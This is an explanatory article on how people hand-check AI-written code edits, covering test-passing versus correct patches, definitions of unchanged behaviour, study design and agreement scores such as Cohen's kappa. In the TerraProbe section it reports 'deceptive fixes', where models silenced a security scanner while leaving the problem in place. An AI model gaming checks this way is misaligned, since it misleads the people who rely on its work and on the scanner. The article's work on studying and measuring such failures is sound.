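# Checking AI-written code edits by hand: how far reviewers agree, what it costs and where their labels mislead

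## What does it mean to check a code edit by hand?

A code edit, or patch, is a change to existing source code. Programmers usually read it as a diff, which lists the lines removed and added. To check an edit by hand, a person (the rater) reads it, compares it with a description of what it should do, and labels it, for example as correct, incorrect or unsure. Researchers use these labels to measure how often a code-editing AI gets its edits right and how accurately an automatic checker judges edits. A study uses the labels as ground truth when it treats them as correct and scores a tool against them.

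A very small edit is enough to show most of the difficulties. Suppose a Python function receives a value called `items` and ends with this line:

```
return items[0] if items else None
```

An edit replaces it with:

```
return next(iter(items), None)
```

The original line returns the first element of `items`, or `None` (Python's value for "nothing") if `items` is empty. The edited line creates an iterator, an object that supplies elements one at a time, and takes one element from it. If the iterator has no elements, `next()` returns its default, here `None`, according to the documentation quoted in Python Cheatsheet's *Python next() built-in function*. The two lines return the same result for every list, but they differ when `items` is itself `None`. The original line returns `None`, because Python treats `None` as false in a condition. The edited line raises a `TypeError`, because `iter()`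 raises one for any value that Python cannot step through, according to Python Cheatsheet's *Python iter() built-in function*.

### How tests judge an edit

People ask language models for edits in two main ways. In instructed code editing, a developer selects some code and types a request in ordinary language. Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur (2026) report in *Edit, But Verify* that such requests make up roughly 19% of real-world conversations with coding assistants. In issue resolution, the model receives a bug report or feature request from a project's issue tracker, together with the whole codebase, and has to produce a patch. Jimenez and colleagues set up the task this way in *SWE-bench* (2023), and later benchmarks have mostly extended the design to other languages and kinds of task, according to the survey *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026).

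In both cases tests usually determine whether the edit succeeded. A test runs the code on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected one. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and must pass after the edit. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) explains that they typically come from the change a human developer made to resolve the same issue. Pass-to-pass tests pass on the old code and must still pass after the edit, which guards against damage to existing functions. Every task in *SWE-bench* has at least one fail-to-pass test, 40% have two or more, and a median of 51 further tests cover existing behaviour. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) sets out the official protocol, under which an attempt fails if it fails any test of either kind.

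Suppose the instruction behind the example edit was "Accept any iterable, not only lists, and return `None` if it is empty." (An iterable is anything Python can step through one element at a time, such as a set or an open file.) A fail-to-pass test could use the set `{4}` as input and check that the result is 4. The original line raises an error because the elements of a set have no positions, while the edited line returns 4. Pass-to-pass tests could use `[4, 5]` and `[]`. The edit passes all three tests. No test uses `None` as input, so nobody learns that the function now fails on it.

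This shows only that the edit is a test-passing patch, because the tests cover a finite number of inputs, often chosen by someone who had one particular fix in mind. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, describe a case from SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. With a certain setting switched off, SymPy failed to create a point in the plane and reported imaginary coordinates where there were none. An AI-written patch skipped the check whenever the setting was off. The error disappeared and the tests passed, but SymPy now also accepted points whose coordinates really were imaginary. To judge the patch, Wang and colleagues had to read the definitions of two functions elsewhere in the codebase as well as compare the patch with the developer's own fix.

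Test suites for instructed editing can be even thinner. In EDIT-Bench, a benchmark of 108 requests from working developers, Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur found a median of four tests per problem, and 14 problems had only one test. They conclude that such benchmarks are fairly reliable for checking whether a model made the requested change, but less reliable for checking whether it left everything else alone.

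For these reasons researchers turn to human readers, who can think about inputs that no test contains. The practice is well established in automatic program repair, the field that builds tools to fix bugs without a programmer. *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* (Ye, Martinez and Monperrus, 2019) describes the usual procedure, in which analysts, typically the people who built the tool, compare each patch that passes the tests with the human-written one. They label the patch correct if it is identical to the human-written one or if they judge the two to be equivalent in meaning.

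### Three questions behind one label

The label "correct" can answer at least three different questions:

- Does the edit meet its specification, that is, whatever states what it should do?
- Does it preserve all other behaviour?
- Would a maintainer, one of the people who decide what enters the project's code, accept it?

Fail-to-pass tests help show whether an edit meets the specification, and pass-to-pass tests whether it preserves other behaviour. Acceptance also depends on matters that tests rarely cover, such as readability and the project's conventions. When the evaluation organisation METR (2026) had maintainers review AI-written patches, they rejected many that had passed the tests. The three main reasons METR offered them for rejection were that the patch does not resolve the issue, breaks other code or has poor code quality. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, the company Cognition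 describes a benchmark whose main question is whether the maintainer would actually merge the change. Its graders combine hidden tests with a rubric, a set of written requirements. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, maintainers write the rubric, which covers correct behaviour, regressions, style and project conventions.

The example edit gets a different answer to each question. It meets the specification, because the function now accepts any iterable and returns `None` for an empty one. It does not preserve all other behaviour, because a call with `None` used to work and now raises an error. Whether a maintainer would accept it depends on facts that appear in neither the instruction nor the edit. If another part of the project passes `None` to mean "no results found", the maintainer will ask for a correction. If every caller passes a real collection, the maintainer may accept the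 edit, and may even prefer an early error to letting `None` pass further through the program.

The answers would change again if the developer had written "simplify this line without changing what it does". Preserving behaviour would then be the specification, so the call with `None` would count against the edit on both questions. A maintainer could also reject an equivalent rewrite because it has no benefit. If researchers don't tell raters which question to answer, two raters can therefore give the same edit opposite labels without either making a mistake.

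### What the rater compares the edit with

Raters may work from an issue text, an instruction, a reference patch or the original program, and each leaves something undecided.

An issue describes a problem but rarely the details of its solution. Wang and colleagues examined 77 test-passing patches that behaved differently from the developer's patch on at least one input. They could not determine whether 51 of these were correct, even with the issue, the tests and the codebase, because the issue did not specify the detail on which the two patches differed. In one case, the plotting library Matplotlib crashed when a user tried to save a figure object to a file. The AI-written patch left out the figure's link to its drawing surface when saving, and the link stayed empty after loading. The developer's patch kept the drawing surface available. The issue did not require either behavior.

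Instructions are usually shorter, and the people who write them rarely list what has to stay the same. The benchmark CanItEdit provides two instructions for each of its 105 problems, one detailed and one "lazy" version that may be only a few words. For the example, a lazy version might read "make this work for sets too", which gives the rater no guidance on `None` or even the empty set.

A reference patch, the change that a human developer made for the same task, removes much of this vagueness because it is working code. But it is only one of many possible solutions, and it can contain changes unrelated to the task. Ye and colleagues report a bug in a mathematics library where the human-written patch also added a table of precalculated values. For one input, the human's patch returned 15.104412573075516 and a machine-written patch with a mathematically equivalent formula returned 15.104412573075518,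 so an exact comparison would label the machine's patch wrong. In another case, the machine's patch raised an exception on an invalid number that the human's patch silently ignored, and Ye and colleagues thought the machine's patch could be considered better. They advise against treating the human-written patch as perfect ground truth.

The original program is the natural specification for refactoring, which means restructuring code to improve it without changing its behaviour. Anyone can run the program and get a definite result for every input on which it finishes. But readers can't always tell from the code alone which behaviour was intended, such as whether the author of the original line in the example meant it to return `None` for `None`. The original program is a poor specification for bug fixes because its behaviour includes the bug, so Ye and colleagues generated their comparison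 tests from the human-repaired program instead.

### When does behaviour count as unchanged?

The definition that researchers in refactoring usually start from goes back to William Opdyke. As AlOmar, Mkaouer and colleagues (2021), in *On Preserving the Behavior in Software Refactoring*, report it, the same input values must lead to the same output values before and after the change. *HEC* (2025), on the automatic verification of code transformations, puts functional equivalence in similar terms. In symbols, an edit that turns program *P* into *P′* preserves behaviour if

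*O*(*P*, *x*) = *O*(*P′*, *x*) for every *x* in *D*,

where *D* is the set of inputs that count and *O*(*P*, *x*) is everything that counts as output when *P* runs on *x*. Most of the difficulty lies in choosing *D* and *O*. The example shows how much depends on *D*:

| Value of `items` | Original line | Edited line |
|---|---|---|
| `[4, 5]` | 4 | 4 |
| `[]` | `None` | `None` |
| `None` | `None` | `TypeError` |
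| the set `{4}` | `TypeError` | 4 |
| the dictionary `{"a": 1}` | `KeyError` | `"a"` |
| a generator that produces 4, then 5 | `TypeError` | 4, and the generator has only 5 left |

The edit preserves behaviour if *D* contains only lists, but not if it also contains `None`. Programmers often don't write such limits down. In one case from Ye and colleagues, a test generator exposed a difference between two patches by setting an accuracy threshold to about −1397. The program compares that threshold with absolute values, so a negative number makes no sense, and the researchers dismissed the difference as a false alarm. A human reader can guess such a limit from a variable's name, but two readers may guess differently.

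*Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection* (Gheyi, Melo and colleagues, 2026) defines *O* for Java. Behaviour is the same if client code, meaning other code that uses the program through its public methods, would run unchanged against both versions and get the same return values, printed output, exceptions and externally visible changes of state. A version that no longer compiles counts as changed. In one of the paper's examples, which resembles the `None` case, the original program reads the first element of an empty array only if a condition holds, and the condition is false. A refactoring tool moved the code into a new method and passed the element to it as an argument. Java evaluates arguments before the call, so the program now reads the missing element every time and crashes.

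Researchers also have to choose how closely exceptions must match. Ye and colleagues counted a difference when the type of exception changed or when the same exception came from a different function. The second rule caused two of their six false alarms, and they suggest that researchers may drop it.

Side effects are changes that code makes beyond returning a value. In the last row of the table, the edited line uses up an element of a generator that the caller may still need. Astral, the company behind the Python code checker Ruff, documents a similar edit under the rule *unnecessary-iterable-allocation-for-first-element (RUF015)*. The rule replaces `list(x)[0]` with `next(iter(x))`, a fix that Astral marks as unsafe. The old code goes through the whole collection, while the new code fetches only the first element, so any side effects of fetching the rest are delayed. An empty collection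 also raises a different exception.

Definitions differ on timing, even between two papers that share three authors. Oliveira, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Behavioral Changes in Python Refactoring Implementations with Foundation Models*, include timing and synchronisation in observable behaviour, whereas Gheyi and colleagues rule out tests that depend on time or concurrency. The choice affects even the lists in the example. If another thread empties the list just after the original line has checked it, `items[0]` raises an error. The edited line avoids this error because it has no gap between check and access.

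Reflective access is when a program inspects its own code, for instance by looking up a method by name or reading a function's source text. Gheyi and colleagues exclude it from their tests. Some such limit is unavoidable, because any edit, even renaming a variable, changes the output of a program that prints its own source code.

### No algorithm decides every case

Even with *D* and *O* fixed, no algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they are equivalent. To see why, take any program *Q*. Let *A* be a program that returns 0 immediately, and let *B* be a program that runs *Q*, discards its output and then returns 0. *A* and *B* behave alike exactly when *Q* eventually stops. An algorithm that decided equivalence for all pairs would therefore also decide whether any program stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

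The result concerns a general method, and many particular pairs of programs can still be checked. In *On Propositional Program Equivalence (extended abstract)*, Kappé (2025) suggests either restricting the programming language or adjusting the notion of equivalence. Kappé does the second, calling two programs equivalent if they match whatever their basic statements and conditions happen to mean. A computer can decide this narrower relation, which is still enough to show that a procedure with three loops for visiting the nodes of a tree is equivalent to a quite different-looking one with a single loop. For ordinary refactorings, the toolchain in *Refactoring and Equivalence in Rust* (2026) moves part of a function into a helper function and generates a proof that the result is equivalent to the original. After translation, the proof checker Coq verifies the proof in about a second or less.

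The example doesn't need such tools, because a proof for ordinary lists has only two cases, provided nothing else modifies the list while the code runs. If the list is empty, the original line takes its `else` branch and returns `None`, and `next()` finds no element and returns its default, also `None`. If the list is not empty, the original line returns the element at position 0, and `next()` returns the same element because a list's iterator starts there. Showing a difference is easier, because the single input `None`, which is not a list, is enough. A rater who looks for a differing input and doesn't find one has some evidence that the edit preserves behaviour, but no proof unless the search covered every case.

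## How is a hand-checking study carried out?

A hand-checking study has to turn the opinions of a few readers into labels that other researchers can rely on. In a careful study, the researchers do this in nine steps: they draw a sample of edits, settle the specification, write a rubric, pilot it, hide which tool made each edit, have the raters label independently, let them answer "unsure", resolve disagreements and publish the labels. Each step guards against a particular error, and there is evidence that most of these errors occur.

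Much of that evidence comes from three recent studies. In *Refactoring with LLMs*, Chen Kuang Piao, Paul and colleagues (2025) had two researchers judge refactorings written by language models. In *TerraProbe*, Alsaid, Nebolisa and Abbas (2026) classified AI-written security repairs to Terraform files, which describe cloud infrastructure. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) asked developers to compare pairs of bug fixes.

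### Drawing the sample and fixing the question

Raters can read only a small share of the edits a model produces, and those edits may differ systematically from the rest. *TerraProbe* asked models to repair Terraform files in which a security scanner had found a problem. The researchers called a repair a deceptive fix if the scanner stopped reporting the problem but the problem remained. People judged only the repairs for which Terraform could produce a plan, a preview of what it would change in the cloud. For the main model, this left 14 of 68 repairs to real-world files, and ten of the 14 were deceptive. Many other files had failed because the test environment lacked something they depended on. When the researchers added scaffolding to supply it, Terraform could plan 45 of the repairs, and the raters found no deceptive fixes among the 31 additional ones. Deceptive fixes therefore make up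 71% of the original sample but 22% of all 45 repairs. The paper's headline result uses the original sample.

Drawing a random sample from all edits avoids this problem, provided the raters can judge every edit drawn. A larger sample gives a more precise estimate. The 71% is based on 14 cases, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from 45% to 88%. In a separate check of 100 bug fixes, Zhu and colleagues estimated a share of 82%, with an interval from 74% to 89%.

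The researchers also have to settle on the specification and tell the raters which question to answer about it. Otherwise, raters may give opposite labels only because they are answering different questions. In the study by Zhu and colleagues, agreement differed between two questions that the same three developers answered about the same 100 pairs of patches. On average, any two developers agreed in 84.0% of cases on which patch was easier to review and in 92.3% on which patch preserved the original implementation more faithfully.

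### Writing and piloting the rubric

A rubric is a set of rules for answering the question in particular cases. For the `next(iter(items), None)` edit, it must specify whether `None` counts as an input and whether using up an element of a generator matters.

Without such rules, raters rely more on general impressions, which can mislead them. Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models*, cite findings that people flag fewer errors in assertively phrased output and come to prefer answers with fake references or rich formatting, whether or not the answers are correct. These findings concern model outputs in general, but a coding model often supplies a confident explanation with its edit, which may sway raters who read it in the same way.

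The codebook for *TerraProbe* contains criteria for including and excluding cases, examples of each category and a decision tree. Before the main round, the raters tried it on ten cases so that the researchers could refine it. A pilot like this helps catch rules that seem clear when written but fail on real edits.

The raters still disagreed, mainly about whether a model had got past the scanner by accident, solved part of the problem or evaded the check deliberately. Alsaid and colleagues note that identifying accident or deliberate evasion would take evidence of the model's reasoning, which the edits do not contain. When a pilot turns up a category that raters cannot judge from the edits alone, the researchers should either supply the missing evidence or drop the category.

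Baltes and colleagues describe a procedure in which the pilot grows into the study itself. The researchers put the items in random order and divide them into groups that take one to three hours to judge. Two or three experts go through the first group together and write down decision rules as they talk. For each later group they:

1. rate the items independently;
2. calculate their agreement;
3. discuss the disagreements until they reach consensus;
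4. update the rules so that the same disagreement does not recur.

Once Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected agreement score, passes 0.8 and stays there for two or three groups, a single rater may continue alone.

### Hiding who or what made the edit

People judge the same code differently depending on who they think wrote it. *Automatic Bias Detection in Source Code Review* (2025) summarises several experiments on this. Participants criticised supposedly computer-generated code as too complex and hard to understand, although people had written it. Both men and women were harsher on a contribution when it appeared under a woman's name, but said they had not considered gender. Eye-tracking showed that reviewers looked at information beyond the code more than they said they did. Raters therefore can't be relied on to ignore the source of an edit, so researchers do better to hide it from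 them.

Hiding authors' names only partly conceals who wrote the code. Murphy-Hill, Dicker and colleagues (2021), in *Engineering Impacts of Anonymous Author Code Review*, withheld names during 5,217 code reviews by 300 engineers at Google, and the reviewers could often guess the author anyway. Review times and review quality appeared consistent with and without names, according to Google's *Using research to make code review more equitable*. Hiding names therefore seems to do little harm, though this experiment gives no sign that it makes reviewers more accurate.

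Raters may also recognise which language model wrote a patch. For one bug that needed a one-line fix, Zhu and colleagues found that the typical patch ranged from 2 to 60 inserted lines depending on the model. A rater who knew the models well could make a fair guess at which one wrote a patch from its length alone. The researchers hid the models' names and the study's own measurements from the raters. They also balanced which patch of a pair appeared first, in case raters favoured one position.

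### Labelling independently, with the option "unsure"

If a rater sees a colleague's label before choosing their own, the agreement between the two partly measures the colleague's influence. Experiments on code review give mixed evidence on how strong this influence is.

Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020), in *Primers or Reminders?*, tested whether an existing comment about a bug affects what the next reviewer finds. In their experiment with 85 developers, the comments reminded reviewers of bugs they would otherwise have missed, and reviewers were no less likely to find other types. The researchers had expected reviewers to look for more bugs of the same type and overlook others, according to *First Come First Served* (2022).

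Starting from a complete review seems to affect reviewers more than seeing a single comment. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, planted 48 problems in small programs and had 29 developers carry out 72 reviews. Some reviews started from scratch, some from a review by ChatGPT, and some from a supposedly automatic review that listed every planted problem. Developers kept 89% of the issues ChatGPT had raised. Those given either kind of review mostly looked at the places it flagged, while those working unaided varied widely in where they commented. ChatGPT's review helped developers find a larger number of minor problems but not of serious ones, and it saved no time.

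Reviewers may see a single comment as leaving the rest of the code unchecked, but assume that a full review has already covered everything. A label with a written justification is closer to the full review. If two raters look only in the same places, they will miss the same errors, and their agreement will rise as their accuracy falls. Neither experiment tested how raters are affected by having just read a plausible but wrong patch, or by having a reference patch in front of them, as raters in program repair usually do. Until someone tests this, it would be prudent to have raters write down what a correct edit must do before they see any solution.

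An "unsure" option keeps guesses from being recorded as judgments. It matters much more in some studies than in others. Zhu and colleagues had one annotator read 100 passing fixes that, according to an automatic measure, changed far more code than necessary. The annotator found unnecessary edits in 79, judged 17 to be valid alternative fixes and marked 4 as unclear. However the unclear cases are counted, the share of fixes with unnecessary edits stays between 79% and 83%. But Wang and colleagues could not decide about 51 of their 77 patches, so without an "unsure" option most of their labels would have been guesses.

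### A vote, a discussion or a ruling

Researchers should calculate agreement before the raters discuss their labels. Suppose two raters label 100 edits and agree on 85, then talk through the other 15 and settle them all. Their agreement is now 100%, as it would be if they had first agreed on just 50 and settled the rest. Only the figure from before the discussion measures how often the rubric leads two people to the same label when they work separately.

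The consensus label can then come from a vote, a discussion or a ruling by a third person, and the choice can change the label. For the example edit, under a rubric that counts `None` as an input, two raters might try several lists and label the behaviour unchanged, while another tries `None` and gets a `TypeError`. A vote would produce the wrong label by two to one. In a discussion, the rater who found the error can show the others the input, which settles the disagreement. Discussion suits judgments about behaviour better than a vote does, because one differing input proves that the behaviour changed, however many raters missed it.

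A vote makes more sense than a discussion for preferences, such as which of two patches is easier to read, where no single piece of evidence could settle the question. A vote also keeps the judgments independent, whereas in a discussion the more senior or stubborn rater may prevail without being right. This is especially worrying when one rater designed the study. A third person's ruling ends a deadlock between two raters, but it leaves the hardest cases to one person's judgment. The ruling is more useful if that person judges the edit before seeing the two earlier labels.

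### A refactoring study without tests

The study by Chen Kuang Piao and colleagues shows how these choices work out when raters have no tests to fall back on. It uses the software engineer Martin Fowler's catalogue of 61 types of refactoring, each with a short example of code before and after the change. The researchers gave the "before" code to two models, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, with four kinds of instruction:

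- only the name of the refactoring;
- the name and Fowler's step-by-step directions;
- the name and a formal rule that a detection tool uses to recognise the refactoring;
- only the general aim of improving the code without changing its external behaviour.

Rules existed for 46 of the 61 types, so each model had 61 + 61 + 46 + 61 = 229 scenarios. The researchers ran each model on them five times and picked one run at random for checking.

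The study had no tests because many of the examples are fragments. One, which renames a function from `circum` to `circumference`, contains only the function's signature, so there is no body to run. Two researchers therefore judged all 458 results individually. They compared each with Fowler's "after" version, labelled it successful or unsuccessful, and discussed their conflicts until they resolved them. Cohen's kappa, an agreement score corrected for chance, was 0.864 for GPT-4o-mini's refactorings and 0.774 for DeepSeek's. These values must describe the labels before discussion, since discussion settled every conflict.

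With step-by-step directions, the raters accepted 83.6% of GPT-4o-mini's refactorings and all of DeepSeek's. With only the general aim, they accepted 29.5% and 36.1%. These figures are low in large part because the models were told to improve the code without changing its behaviour, but the raters checked whether they had achieved the purpose of Fowler's particular refactoring. A model that made a different but sound improvement could therefore fail. The label "successful" combines whether the edit preserved behaviour with whether it was the refactoring Fowler had in mind, and readers can't separate the two.

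The fragments were also difficult to label because the models filled in missing code, which is partly why their versions average between 9 and 15 lines while the "before" examples average fewer than four. There may be no answer to whether invented code preserves a fragment's behaviour, but the raters had only two labels to choose from.

The paper does not report a rubric, a pilot, the raters' experience, how long they took or whether they knew which model had written each edit. It also does not give the number of conflicts between raters, although it reports five disagreements for a smaller task, checking 42 refactorings that a tool had detected. These gaps matter because some of the results rest on very few labels. Chen Kuang Piao and colleagues count 48 types of refactoring on which DeepSeek succeeded every time, compared with 14 for GPT-4o-mini. Each type has at most four labels per model,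 so changing a single label would remove a type from the count.

The paper's figures also conflict with each other. The success rates for the four kinds of instruction imply that the raters accepted about 58% of GPT-4o-mini's refactorings and 80% of DeepSeek's. A later passage, which compares the raters with language models acting as judges, gives 80% for GPT-4o-mini and 50% for DeepSeek. Anyone with the individual labels could find the mistake quickly, but the paper lists only datasets, scripts and an evaluation framework among its released materials. Alsaid and colleagues, by contrast, list the codebook, all three raters' raw labels and a log of how they reconciled them.

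### What the three designs can show

| | Chen Kuang Piao and colleagues | Alsaid and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | Two researchers | Three, including the primary author | Three developers from outside the research group |
| Items | 229 refactorings for each of two models | 30 security repairs | 100 pairs of bug fixes |
| Question | Did the refactoring succeed? | Which categories of a taxonomy apply? | Which patch is easier to review, and which is more faithful? |
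| Pilot | None reported | 10 cases | None reported |
| Final label | Discussion | Reconciliation, with a log | Majority vote |
| Agreement | Kappa 0.864 and 0.774 | Kappa 0.75 to 0.81 between pairs of raters, alpha 0.76 | Fleiss' kappa 0.690 and 0.850 |

Only the refactoring study measures agreement on whether edits are right, and it covers far more edits than any other study. Its kappa values are good evidence that the two researchers applied similar standards, but not that those standards detect changes in behaviour, because nobody ran the code.

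*TerraProbe* reports how far raters agreed when they classified deceptive fixes by mechanism, intent, security impact and difficulty of detection. It reports no separate score for the earlier decision about whether a repair was deceptive, although the 71% depends on that decision. It also doesn't explain how the researchers chose the 30 cases. The three models together produced only 27 deceptive fixes in the main comparison, so the 30 must have included other cases. Nine of the main model's ten deceptive fixes evaded the same scanner check in much the same way. Raters who agree on one of those nine will probably agree on the rest, so the sample is less informative than 30 varied cases would be. However, two of the three raters came from outside the project, which makes it less likely that the raters agreed merely because they shared the project's assumptions.

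The design by Zhu and colleagues is the best protected against bias, although the raters were volunteers who knew the researchers personally. It had the narrower purpose of validating an automatic measure of how much more code a model changes than the smallest fix requires. The measure matched the raters' majority choice in 94.8% of decided pairs on ease of review and in 96.9% on faithfulness, which strongly supports using it to study unnecessary changes. Both patches in every pair had already passed the tests, so the raters never judged correctness, and the results do not show how well people recognise a wrong patch.

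### What the community guidelines ask for

The guidelines by Baltes and colleagues, which 22 researchers wrote and last revised in June 2026, distinguish what authors must do from what they should do. Authors should have people check a model's output when its quality matters and no suitable reference data or measure exists. If they do, they must define in the paper what the raters are judging, describe how they measured it, and share any questionnaire or scale they developed. If a language model replaces human raters in a research task, authors must explain whether and how this is justified.

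Most of the other steps are recommendations. Authors should plan the human check early, explain how they combined the labels, and report agreement, preferably for each round. They should also discuss differences in the raters' expertise and, where a judgment depends on values or culture, describe the raters' backgrounds. Calculating the necessary sample size statistically is optional. According to the guidelines, related fields commonly use 100 comparisons without further justification.

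For agreement, they repeat the thresholds of Klaus Krippendorff, after whom alpha is named. Data with an alpha of at least 0.8 count as reliable, data with an alpha from 0.667 up to 0.8 allow only tentative conclusions, and researchers should discard data with a lower alpha. By this standard, the 0.76 in *TerraProbe* allows only tentative conclusions, although it exceeds the study's own target, a kappa of 0.61.

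*One Skill Too Many* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a study of add-on instructions for coding agents, follows much of this advice. Two raters checked random samples of a language model's labels, usually 100 at a time, without seeing the model's answers. The paper reports one alpha for agreement between the two raters and another for agreement between their consensus and the model. These were 0.84 and 0.80 for sorting code repositories by type, and 0.74 and 0.71 for sorting the instructions by type. Readers can therefore see that people also found the second task harder, and need not attribute all the disagreement to the model.

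Baltes and colleagues warn against treating reliable labels as valid. Raters with clear rules can agree and still be wrong, and researchers can often only argue that their raters and rules should produce valid labels.

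## What does an agreement score say about whether labels are right?

Researchers often cannot independently check their labels, so they report how far the raters agreed. In *On Reliability of Patch Correctness Assessment*, Le, Bao and colleagues (2018) had professional developers label patches from repair tools. They used the developers' agreement as a "proxy for annotation quality", which they describe as common practice. The quality of this proxy depends on the mix of edits in the sample and on whether the raters tend to make the same mistakes.

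### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement is the share of items to which raters gave the same label. Suppose two raters label 100 edits as follows:

| | Rater B: correct | Rater B: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A: correct | 85 | 5 |
| Rater A: incorrect | 5 | 5 |

The two raters agree on 85 + 5 = 90 of the 100 edits, so raw agreement is 90%. But raters who labelled at random would also agree on many edits. Each rater here called 90 edits correct. If each had picked those 90 at random, we would expect both to say "correct" for 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of edits and "incorrect" for 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, giving 82% agreement by chance.

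Cohen's kappa measures how far the raters got beyond this level. With *A* for raw agreement and *E* for the agreement expected by chance,

κ = (*A* − *E*) / (1 − *E*).

κ divides the raters' agreement above chance by the most agreement above chance they could have reached. Here κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. κ is 1 when raters always agree, 0 when they agree exactly as often as chance predicts, and negative when they agree less often than that.

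Chance agreement also depends on the number of labels. Artstein and Poesio explain in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* that people who pick at random between two equally likely labels agree half the time, but only a third of the time with three. A raw percentage from a study with an "unsure" option is therefore not comparable with one from a study without it.

### Several raters and missing labels

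Fleiss' kappa uses the same formula for three or more raters, but counts agreement in pairs. If *n* raters label an edit and *n*ₖ of them choose label *k*, the share of pairs that agree on this edit is

Σₖ *n*ₖ(*n*ₖ − 1) / (*n*(*n* − 1)).

*A* is the share of rater pairs that agree on an edit, averaged over all edits. If two of three raters accept an edit and one rejects it, one of the three pairs agrees, so the share is one third. *E* is Σₖ *p*ₖ², where *p*ₖ is the proportion of all labels, pooled across raters, that are *k*.

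Suppose three raters all label 80 edits "correct", all label 10 "incorrect", and split two to one in favor of "correct" on the other 10. Then *A* = 0.90 + 0.10 × 1/3 = 0.933. Of the 300 labels, 260 are "correct", so *E* = (260/300)² + (40/300)² = 0.769, and Fleiss' kappa is 0.71.

Despite its name, Fleiss's kappa is not quite an extension of Cohen's, because it calculates chance agreement from everyone's pooled labels rather than from each rater's own proportions. The two scores differ when one rater is stricter than another. If one rater accepts 95 of 100 edits, the other accepts only 75 of those, and both reject the remaining 5, Cohen's kappa is 0.27 and Fleiss's is 0.22. According to Artstein and Poesio, the choice between them should depend on whether researchers want to know about these particular raters or about raters in general.

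Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ,

where *D*ₒ is the disagreement observed and *D*ₑ the disagreement expected by chance. It is 0 when raters cannot tell the items apart or assign labels at random, according to *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability* (2021). If every disagreement counts the same, alpha differs from Fleiss' kappa only by a correction for small samples, which in the example with three raters changes the score by about 0.001.

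Alpha has two advantages for labelling edits. It works with missing labels, so Le and colleagues could leave out "I don't know" answers when they calculated alpha, but had to treat them as a third label for kappa. Researchers can also give disagreements different weights, such as 1 for "correct" against "incorrect" and 0.5 for "correct" against "unsure". Different weights produce different scores from the same labels, so it is safer to choose the weights before labelling starts.

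### Where the verbal bands come from

Papers often describe a kappa score with a word such as "substantial". Landis and Koch (1977) introduced the usual words in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* to discuss a single example, and called the divisions between them "clearly arbitrary". In that example, a neurologist in Winnipeg and another in New Orleans sorted the same patients into four classes, from certain multiple sclerosis to doubtful or none. They agreed on 43% of the Winnipeg patients and 48% of the New Orleans patients.

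Later authors adjusted the cut-offs or set new ones. In *Benchmarking Kappa for Software Process Assessment Reliability Studies*, El Emam (1998) doubted that scales from medicine suited software work. El Emam collected 70 kappas from assessments in which professionals graded how well software projects carried out their development practices, and set the cut-offs at the quartiles of those kappas.

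| Scale | Bands | Word for 0.44 |
|---|---|---|
| Landis and Koch | below 0 poor, 0 to 0.20 slight, 0.21 to 0.40 fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial, above 0.80 almost perfect | moderate |
| Altman | up to 0.20 poor, 0.21 to 0.40 fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 good, above 0.80 very good | moderate |
| Fleiss | below 0.40 poor, 0.40 to 0.75 intermediate to good, above 0.75 excellent | intermediate to good |
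| El Emam | below 0.45 poor, 0.45 to 0.62 moderate, 0.63 to 0.78 substantial, above 0.78 excellent | poor |

Krippendorff's thresholds are stricter, and a researcher who applied them would discard data with a score of 0.44. Le and colleagues point out a similar conflict at higher scores, some of which are "substantial" on one scale and "fair" on another.

El Emam's scale at least has an empirical basis, but it only ranks a score among earlier ones. If most earlier assessments were unreliable, an "excellent" one could be unreliable too. A threshold for when labels are good enough for a particular decision would be more useful, but El Emam found no clear basis for setting one. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* says that what counts as good agreement depends on how the labels will be used. Labels that are good enough to separate a strong tool from a weak one may be useless for finding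 the few edits that break a program.

### The same raw agreement can give different kappas

Now suppose the two raters label another 100 edits. They both accept 45, both reject 45 and disagree on the other 10, of which each rater accepts five. Raw agreement is again 90%, but each rater now accepts half of the edits, so chance agreement is only 50% and κ = (0.90 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.80. That is well above the earlier 0.44, even though the raters disagree on the same number of edits.

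The two sets differ in how often the raters agreed on rejections. In the first set, each rater rejected ten edits, and the other agreed on only five of them. In the second, each rejected 50, and the other agreed on 45, so anyone who needs to trust a rejection has good reason to prefer the second set. Raw agreement doesn't show this difference because nearly all the agreement in the first set comes from edits that both raters accepted.

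Kappa can drop to zero or below even when raw agreement is high. In *Writing Bug Reports for Software Repair Agents*, Bruno, Giagnorio and colleagues (2026) had two annotators mark the kinds of information in each issue from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that people have screened. For the label "summary", a general statement of the problem, raw agreement was 96.6% and kappa was −0.02. In the final labels, all 441 bug reports contain a summary. Kappa would fall just below zero if each annotator missed the summary in a few reports, but never in the same ones.

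Two other labels from the study had almost the same raw agreement as each other:

| Label | Share of bug reports with it | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment, such as the operating system | 48% | 94.1% | 0.88 |
| File in which the problem occurs | 5% | 93.4% | 0.19 |

The final "summary" labels are probably correct, since almost every report has a summary. The low kappa means only that the sample contains no evidence that the annotators would recognise a report without one. These labels describe issue texts, but the same reasoning applies to edits. If nearly all the edits in a sample are correct, high raw agreement is little evidence that the raters can recognise an incorrect one.

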